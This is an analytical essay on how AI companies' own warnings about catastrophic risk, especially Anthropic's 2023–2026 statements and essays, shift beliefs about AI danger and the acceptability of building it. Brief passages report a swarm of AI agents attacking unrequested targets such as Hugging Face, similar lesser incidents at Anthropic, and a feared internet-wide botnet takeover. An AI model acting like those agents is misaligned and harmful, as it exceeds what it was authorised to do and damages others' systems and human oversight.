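# How an AI Developer's Public Warnings Affect Beliefs about AI Risk

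## What AI companies say about the dangers of their own systems

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn the public that such systems could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Their leaders have given these warnings in signed statements, essays, interviews and testimony to lawmakers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has written about these dangers most extensively. Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have signed similar warnings.

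Companies rarely volunteer that their product might end in disaster, and an outsider might expect a company that believed this to stop building it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report on the first joint warning, remarked on the "unusual position" of executives who called for tighter regulation of a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build". Anthropic acknowledges its own "peculiar position" in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The company calls its choice "a calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front than to leave that place to others.

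People who hear an AI company warn about its own systems may take the danger more seriously, since the warning comes from those who know the systems best. They may also conclude that if worried people are building the systems anyway, building them must be acceptable, or at least unstoppable.

### Terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for AI developers, uses the term more broadly, for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Company leaders warn of harms ranging from lost office jobs to extinction, and a warning that makes someone more worried about jobs may not change their beliefs about catastrophic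 risk.

A *channel of effect* is a way a company raises or lowers catastrophic risk. The channel discussed here is the beliefs of the general public and of *elites*, who are people with unusual influence over AI policy or opinion, such as lawmakers, officials, AI researchers, investors and journalists. These audiences may hear different things. A congressional aide might closely study a 38-page essay that few voters will read, while a television interview may reach far more people but contain much less argument.

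A developer's messaging about AI risk can change beliefs in two ways. The *credibility effect* is the change it causes in how likely or serious people think catastrophic AI risk is. The *normalization effect* is the change it causes in how acceptable or inevitable people think it is to build systems that might pose that risk. Both are differences from a *counterfactual*, which is what people would have believed if the developer had said nothing or something else. Either effect can be negative. Listeners may believe in the danger less if they take a warning for sales talk, and those who take it at face value may decide that nobody should be allowed to build the systems.

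The effects can occur together because they concern different beliefs. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and that no private company should take such a risk. After a year of essays and meetings, the senator puts the chance at 10% but also thinks a careful American company should build powerful AI first. The credibility effect is nine percentage points, and the senator has also become more willing to accept companies building the technology. Anthropic's "calculated bet" passage could have both effects on a reader within a few lines, since it first describes a technology that may be among the most dangerous in history and then bases its argument on the premise that powerful AI may be coming regardless. The senator's change of mind could make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on what the senator then does.

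### The record from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

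The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The organizers wanted to change opinion, and in their announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views that people can voice without seeming like cranks. On the statement's page, the Center says it also aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such worries only in private.

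Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, had signed a different letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading labs signed it. In the spring of 2023, company leaders were more willing to say that the danger was large than to support a pause. Some made concrete requests elsewhere. Altman favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models, and he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

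Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about AI's benefits and sketches a world in which everything goes right. He opened it by complaining that people took him for a "doomer" because he talked so much about risk, and he wrote that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. Some readers who worried about extinction objected that Anthropic had published nothing as accessible about that possibility. Others replied that Amodei had signed the 2023 statement and had raised the danger in written testimony to the Senate.

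In January 2026 Amodei published a darker companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027, with perhaps 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He then listed what a national security adviser should fear from such a country: AI systems that might have hostile aims of their own, terrorists who use the systems' skills, a dictator or company that uses them to seize power, mass unemployment, and possible instability from very fast change. He did not think disaster was inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and he said the odds were good if people acted carefully. But he wanted to "jolt people awake". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written from an advance copy, led with the warning that superhuman intelligence could do "civilization-level damage".

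The policy Amodei asked for in that essay was modest compared with the dangers he described. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, quoted him as writing that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would make every frontier developer disclose what it does about safety. He argued that government should begin with limited rules and gather evidence on whether stronger ones are needed, partly because he thought extreme demands had produced a backlash after 2023.

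By June, Amodei no longer thought disclosure laws were enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he first defended his earlier support for them. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have aimed at the wrong things. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, he argued that a fixed list of requirements for future models may put 95% of the effort into ones that hardly matter and leave out some of the largest dangers. Anthropic had therefore backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

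He attributed the change to new evidence, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He said it had put the strategic importance of AI "beyond doubt". He now wanted AI regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He added that AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than an airplane, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

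The next change came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared this could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

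Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. The third step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei made the same case on television in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (CBS News, 2026), where he said the pace was a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

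In the September essay, Amodei also explains why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he wrote that studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims match its makers') was like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, in his view, there was plenty to study. This is a coherent reason for asking late, but it also means that he signed the 2023 statement about extinction three years before he thought slowing down would be of any use, which readers of that statement could hardly have guessed.

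*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would give government a say over the pace of frontier development. The newest element was a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Under the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the developer of a much stronger model could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after it exists. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, contrasted the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended for everyone and attributed the gap to investor and competitive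 pressure. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier in November.

Anthropic also changed its position on state laws. Its June legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have left states free to regulate matters, such as child safety, that fell outside the safety functions covered by a federal law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by November Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states able to go further in most areas.

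Within eleven months, the request grew from disclosure to tests that can block a release, and then to a slower pace for the whole industry. The stated danger grew much less than the request did, since the 2023 warnings were already about extinction. Amodei mostly revised his view of how near the danger was and how much anyone could usefully do about it. Critics explain the timing differently. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

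In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, both favour pacing the frontier, but he means something narrower by it. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives, which could include a long halt. Lifland, writing for the same group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiations with China.

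### Other developers

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September call to slow AI development on the day it appeared, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), a report for the entertainment and media site TheWrap. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), a hostile commentary, the longtime AI researcher Goertzel describes Hassabis as joining "more cautiously". All four men had thus publicly warned about AI while continuing to build it.

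Meta is the clearest contrast. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader from Meta had signed the statement. Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, did not sign, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, both did. A missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible in a Facebook broadcast in July 2017. He later softened his position. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of July 2025, he announced that Meta was pursuing AI beyond human ability, and acknowledged that this would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about which models it gave away. This conceded that there were safety concerns in general, but fell far short of the 2023 statement's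 warning about extinction.

Microsoft's leaders were split. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed the extinction statement. Two weeks later, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Steven Levy of Wired that he was not worried about human-level AI arriving, even quickly, because it would mean abundance for billions of people. His remark and Zuckerberg's letter both predate the warnings of 2026, so they may not reflect what the two men think now.

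These differences give a rough idea of what the public might think if a developer like Anthropic gave no warnings. Meta, for example, builds advanced AI without telling people it might kill them. But the comparison is loose because Meta also differs from Anthropic in its products, its reputation and its practice of releasing models for anyone to download, and any of these could affect how the public sees it.

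### Belief and the other channels

In the November essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Rivals, he says, can copy its safety techniques once it publishes them. When job candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He also argues that Anthropic's public analysis of the risks should improve society's oversight of AI. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing, Anthropic draws others both into better safety practice and into the race itself, and he thinks the practice is still far from good enough to justify the added racing.

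That argument compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it. Measuring the effect of the company's messaging requires a narrower comparison, between the actual world and one where Anthropic trains the same models but its leaders keep quiet or speak differently. Someone could think that Anthropic's warnings do good and its products do harm, or the reverse.

In practice, the channels are hard to separate. Amodei himself says that Mythos Preview, a product, did much to make policymakers receptive, so some of the alarm that followed would have come without an essay. The swarm incident was news before he wrote about it. Murphy reports that an Anthropic employee had resigned only days before the September essay, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". A shift in opinion that month would therefore have at least three possible causes, only one of which is the company's messaging.

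Lobbying is easy to confuse with persuasion because the same people do both, often on the same day. Alongside the June essay, Anthropic released a proposed law on testing frontier models, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for it and for a companion plan on lost jobs. A legislator might support the bill out of a new fear of AI, but might also support it because it was well drafted or because of money spent on the campaign, without any change of belief. A vote for the bill is therefore much stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than of a credibility effect.

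The training delay has a small direct effect on the technology, but it can also affect how people interpret Anthropic's warnings. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. A lawmaker who agrees may take the delay as proof that Amodei means what he says.

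## When a company's warning about its own product is believable

A warning should change a listener's beliefs less if the speaker would probably have given it even without any danger. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A smoke alarm that sounds in 90% of fires and on 1% of evenings without a fire has a likelihood ratio of 90. An alarm that also sounds whenever someone makes toast detects just as many fires but has a far lower ratio, and people soon stop responding to it.

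Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the catastrophic risk from AI is high, and that any speaker would have a 60% chance of warning if it were. An independent scientist gains little from a false alarm and would have only a 10% chance of warning if the risk were low. Out of 100 imagined worlds, the risk is high in 20, and the scientist warns in 12 of them. The risk is low in the other 80, and the scientist warns in 8. The scientist therefore warns in 20 worlds, and the risk is high in 12 of those, so a listener who hears the warning should now put the chance of high risk at 60%.

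Now a company gives an identical warning. The listener suspects that warnings help to sell AI, and that the company would give one with probability 0.4 even if the risk were low. The company warns in the same 12 dangerous worlds but also in 32 safe ones, so the chance that the risk is high is 12 in 44, or about 27%. The company's likelihood ratio is 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), compared with 6 (0.6 divided by 0.1) for the scientist.

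The company in this example may be honest and may know more about AI than the scientist. The listener discounts its warning because a company that saw no danger might well have issued the same warning. It should still raise the listener's estimate of the risk a little. It would lower the estimate only if the listener thought companies warn more often when the risk is low, perhaps because a company that had seen real danger would hide it.

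Silence is also informative. With the same numbers, a listener who hears no warning from the company should lower their estimate from 20% to about 14%, and one who hears no warning from the scientist should lower it to 10%. The gap between the listener's estimate after a warning and after silence is therefore about 13 percentage points for the company and 50 for the scientist.

Warnings from more companies add less evidence than they might seem to. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. If the three had unrelated motives, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 each would multiply to about 3.4 and raise the listener's probability to 46%. But they sell similar products to similar customers, so if warnings are good business for one, they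 are probably good business for all. In the extreme case, the second and third warnings add no evidence.

### Arguing against one's own interest

The 0.4 probability that the company would warn even if the risk were low is a guess, and much of the dispute about AI companies' sincerity is about what that number should be. If warnings are *cheap talk*, meaning claims that have no consequences for the speaker, a company can issue them regardless of what it believes. A *statement against interest* is a claim that appears to harm the speaker's own interests, and so may be believed more readily. Suppose warnings frighten away so many customers that a company would give one with probability only 0.05 when the risk was low. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and the listener's estimate should rise to 75%, higher than the independent scientist could raise it.

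Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken that used the case of a small western town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Subjects read a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor argued for protecting the river. The experimenters varied whether the lawyer had a background with industry or with environmental groups, and whether the audience was company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The speech persuaded subjects more when it went against what the lawyer's background or audience had led them to expect.

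The experiment also separated two reasons for distrust. Subjects who read that the lawyer had told a friendly audience what it wanted to hear suspected a *reporting bias*, an unwillingness to say what he really thought. They judged him insincere and found him less persuasive. Subjects who read that he had always worked with environmentalists suspected a *knowledge bias*, a skewed view of the facts. They judged him sincere, but he was still less persuasive than a lawyer with a background in industry.

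A listener may doubt that an AI executive such as Amodei means what he says, or may be sure he means it but think that years among people who worry about AI have distorted his judgement. Evidence that he is sincere addresses only the first doubt. His warnings should also carry more weight when he gives them to shareholders than when he gives them to people who are already frightened.

Other experiments mostly had similar results. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 study by Walster, Aronson and colleagues in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Wood lists this among about ten studies in which audiences generally found speakers who defied expectations more honest and expert, and changed their opinions more. But Koeske and Crano found in 1968 that a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but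 persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. If that result carries over, an AI company's obvious interest may hurt it less than the arithmetic above suggests.

These findings may not apply to warnings about AI. The experimenters wrote the pollution story so that subjects would start out neutral, and few people start out neutral about the end of the world. Social judgment theory, on which Wood draws, holds that a message very far from what someone already believes produces little or no change, and a warning of human extinction may be that far from many people's views. The lawyer's interests were also plain, whereas listeners disagree about whether frightening the public helps or hurts an AI company. Those who think it hurts will treat Amodei's essays as statements against interest, while those who think it helps will treat them as advertising.

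Someone who dismisses a warning may still come to believe it later. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people at first discounted material from sources they thought untrustworthy, but over time they tended to separate the content from its source, and their scepticism faded. Psychologists call this delayed gain in persuasion the sleeper effect. Later researchers could reproduce it reliably only under certain conditions, one of which was that the message was strong to begin with. Some people who dismissed the 2023 extinction statement as publicity may now remember the danger but have forgotten who warned them.

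### Whether warnings sell AI

According to the hype critique, a company that calls its product dangerous is really saying that it is powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected early versions of this critique, made in response to the extinction statement. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, which is mostly a way of claiming one would win. He was milder about their motives in an email to the magazine, writing, "They mean well. Most of them." Dan Hendrycks, who organized the statement, replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or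 to ignore them. His reply answers the complaint about distraction but does not address the signatories' motives.

The business news site Quartz responded similarly to Amodei's January 2026 essay. It granted that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic had updated Claude the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because a company that often updates its software will release something close to almost any date it picks for an essay.

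A better test is what the warnings are about. Saying that a model can break into well-defended computers frightens people but also advertises the model, while saying that it may ignore its instructions is a much worse advertisement, since businesses buy AI agents to do as they are told. So the hype critique explains warnings about capability better than warnings about control, and the companies give both. In September Amodei wrote at length about OpenAI's runaway agents. This did Anthropic little harm because the failure was a rival's, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that admission looks like a statement against interest. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen quote them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control".

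Some of the warnings also came before there was much to sell. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes Altman saying at a conference in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark is poor evidence that he was hyping a product, though it hardly suggests that he thought the danger was a reason to stay out of the business.

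The warnings have probably done some harm to the industry's public standing. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several AI chief executives privately feared a movement to ban the technology. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a "monumental political liability" in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. If executives foresaw this and warned anyway, they knowingly took a greater risk than the hype critique assumes. But they may have misjudged the reaction, in which case the harm is weak evidence of what they believed when they spoke.

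A warning that repels consumers could still appeal to investors. Axios argues that portraying AI as immensely powerful and dangerous helps companies raise money because it supports the idea that only a few of them can build it safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the doom talk "part fundraising", along with self-justification, a bid for attention and probably some ego. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. But investors also had ordinary reasons to buy into a fast-growing company, and the size of the deal does not show how much of the money, if any, came because of the warnings. Axios also gives the simplest counterargument, that the executives may just be honest, and notes that their warnings could backfire by leading voters to demand regulation.

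The dates do not settle the matter either. The September essay calling for a slowdown appeared about two months before Anthropic listed its shares, when a warning that doubled as a boast would have been most useful. The training delay was less attractive news for investors, and Lotz notes that Amodei revealed it less than two weeks after the listing. Public shareholders could by then sell if they disliked the news, but a suspicious one might say that the company had waited until it had raised the money.

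### Rules that rivals cannot afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has a more specific explanation. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it oversees. As VandeHei and Allen report his argument, risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. The economic argument is sound, though limited. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in sales spends 0.1 percent of its sales on the test, while the same expense would put a start-up with $10 million in sales out of business.

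Other critics of the companies disagree about what the problem is. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the industry's effective oligopoly to continue unless its revenue keeps growing at a radical pace. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because companies that created the rules don't need to capture them. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A reader who shares Noah's view can believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still distrust the remedy.

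The strength of Sacks's charge depends on whom the rules would cover. The five principles in the November essay are for frontier models, and Amodei's June framework applied only above a certain amount of computing power. Such rules would exempt most small custom models, and a start-up building a frontier model would already have to spend so much on computing that the cost of testing would be a minor obstacle. Safety advocates object to this exemption because people can download smaller models and remove most of their guardrails. Sacks would have a stronger case if Anthropic pushed to extend its rules to small developers.

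The most common defence of Amodei is that he said much the same when he had less to gain. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, grants that "regulate us" is "often the mating call of the scaled incumbent", but points out that Amodei made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, when Anthropic was catching up, and again once Anthropic led. In the November essay, Amodei traces his work on AI's risks to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he did not invent the danger to protect a lead.

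The record of consistency is weaker evidence on two other points. First, Ojha was writing about the June essay, which asked for mandatory testing. Anthropic's call to slow the whole industry came in September, when the company was in front, so the record does not cover the request that would do most to preserve its position. An earlier request would not have been disinterested either, because a company that is behind has a reason to want the leader slowed. The pollution experiment brought out the second weakness. Someone who has worried about AI since 2016 is probably sincere, but people who know this could have predicted the warning and may put it down to temperament. For them, Amodei's change of mind about slowing down could be more informative than his consistency, because he has explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 and named the evidence that changed his view.

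Sacks has also asked why the companies need a law. In response to the September essay, he said that nobody needs Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He thinks the fears are becoming "a panic", as he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), so he was hardly hoping the companies would slow down, but his challenge is still fair. By Amodei's own account, coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. If so, Anthropic gives up very little by asking for it.

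Competition is the usual explanation for why a company keeps building a product it says is dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the idea with hypothetical numbers. If Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, it would expect stopping alone to make the world more dangerous. A company could therefore sincerely fear its product and keep making it, though an audience may still take the continued building as a sign that the danger is tolerable. But a company with no fear would also keep building, so telling the two apart requires looking for smaller things that a sincere company would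 do and an insincere one would not.

### What Anthropic has given up

Delaying a model can be a *costly signal*, an action that shows a company believes its own warning because an insincere company would find it too expensive. Suppose that a delay costs any developer $1 billion in sales, and that looking responsible brings back $600 million in recruits, customers and goodwill. A company that does not believe in the danger would lose $400 million by delaying, so it releases the model on schedule. A company that does believe in it also values the added safety at, say, $700 million, so it comes out $300 million ahead by delaying. But if looking responsible becomes worth $1.5 billion, both companies delay, and outsiders can no longer tell which one believes its warning.

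The last case is a real possibility for Anthropic. Amodei has said that many recruits join because of the company's responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes reward such practices. The better his "race to the top" works, the more a cynical company would gain by joining it. That is good for safety but makes good behaviour weaker evidence that a company believes its own warnings. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can give this claim much weight only where they can see what the company did and what it lost.

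A company's sacrifice affects beliefs about AI risk indirectly, by making its warning more credible. The listener from the earlier example starts with a 20% estimate of the danger and thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. A sincere company warns as the scientist does, while a cynical one warns with probability 0.4 when the risk is low. The company's warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger to about 38%. It also lowers the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 31%, because a cynical company warns more often. The company then delays a model, which the listener thinks a sincere company would do with probability 0.5 and a cynical one with probability 0.2. The chance that the company is sincere rises to 53%, and the listener's estimate of the danger rises to about 45%. However much the company sacrifices, that estimate never exceeds 60%, the level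 it would reach after the scientist's warning, because the sacrifice is evidence only that the company believes its warning, which could still be wrong.

Anthropic lost sales by restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company cited the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software, and turned away everyone else who would have paid for it. But Anthropic also drew attention for having a model too powerful to sell, which is what the hype critique would predict. In June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards. A cynical company might have accepted two months of lost sales in return for that much attention. The episode is some evidence that Anthropic took the hacking risk seriously, and weaker evidence of what it thinks about extinction.

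The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September cost less money but may be the better signal. Amodei wants outsiders from groups such as the testing organization METR to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. According to Amodei, the work had begun by November. An honest developer loses some privacy and staff time under this arrangement, but it is far riskier for a dishonest one, which would be letting in the people most likely to expose it. How much riskier depends on whether the evaluators can publish what they find without the company's approval. The signal will also weaken if rivals adopt the practice, which the accord that the leading labs signed at the White House in September encourages.

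The training delay is harder to judge. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January. The main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the files that contain what it has learned. No incident prompted the decision, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Part of the purpose is plainly commercial, since a thief who copied the weights would have the company's most valuable product.

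The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. The delay therefore gives the world almost no extra time. It could still be a meaningful signal, because that depends on what the delay costs Anthropic, and releasing a product six weeks late can lose sales even if research barely slows. But if research barely slows, Anthropic gives up little of its long-term position, so a company that merely wanted to look careful could accept the same delay.

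The delay may also have been a normal gap in the schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Others replied that faking a pause would throw away the company's reputation for a very small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Another commenter pointed to further sacrifices in the essay, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. These are reasonable guesses about incentives, but the embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's, could find out what Anthropic had planned to do in November and whether it changed course.

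The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research could be a bigger sacrifice, since it would recur with every such model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström thinks the only adequate response is to stop the car. Anthropic has described the wait as an experiment, so it can drop the practice if a rival gets too close. Keeping to it even then would be much stronger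 evidence of sincerity than adopting it was.

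## How warning while building could make the building seem acceptable

People who hear Anthropic warn about AI also know that Anthropic is building it. Many will reason that those who understand these systems best would stop if they thought the danger was serious. They then treat the company's conduct as evidence that the danger is not serious, and this can outweigh the warning.

### What the building suggests about the danger

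The listener in the earlier example began with a 20% estimate that the catastrophic risk from AI is high, and the company's warning raised it to 27%. Out of 100 imagined worlds, the company warned in 12 where the risk was high and in 32 where it was low. Suppose the listener also thinks that a company would keep building with probability 0.5 if the risk were high and 0.95 if it were low. The company then both warns and builds in 6 of the high-risk worlds and about 30 of the low-risk ones, so the listener's estimate falls to about 16%, which is lower than it was before the warning.

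A company that builds and says nothing leaves the listener even less worried, at about 12%. The company that warns while building does some good by comparison, since its warning adds nearly five percentage points. But it does far worse than a company that warns and then stops, which would take the listener to about 79%. Only the comparison with the silent company measures the credibility effect. The gap of more than 60 points between the company that stops and the one that warns while building comes from the decision to build. Anthropic's defenders tend to compare it with a silent developer and its critics with one that stops, so they can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether the company is helping.

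The result is the same whichever the listener learns first. Most people knew that AI companies were building AI before they heard any of them warn about it. In the example, these people's estimate was already 12%, and the warning raised it to 16%.

These figures depend on assumptions that a real listener might not share. One is that silence is not evidence of risk either way, which is reasonable for a company that nobody expected to comment. If silence does count as evidence, as it did earlier when it lowered the estimate to 14%, building in silence lowers the estimate to about 8%, and the warning looks more useful. The calculation also assumes that, at any given level of risk, a company that warns is just as likely to keep building as any other. That is doubtful, because a company frightened enough to speak up is probably also more likely to stop. If the listener thinks that a company that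 had warned in a dangerous world would keep building with probability only 0.3, the estimate falls to about 11%, and the warning backfires slightly even compared with silence.

The 0.5 is the most disputable number. A listener who thinks competition would push even a frightened company to continue might put it at 0.9, and would end at 26%, almost as worried as after the warning alone. The break-even point is about 0.63. A developer that wants people to believe its warnings therefore has to explain why a frightened company would keep going, and the usual explanation is that others will build the technology anyway. This explanation strengthens the credibility effect, because listeners who accept it will take the danger more seriously, but it also adds to the normalization effect, because they will come to see the building as unavoidable.

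Karpf reads Amodei's conduct this way, citing Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and adds, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raised a similar suspicion about an earlier step. Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for the listing only days before it published a June warning about AI that designs its own successors.

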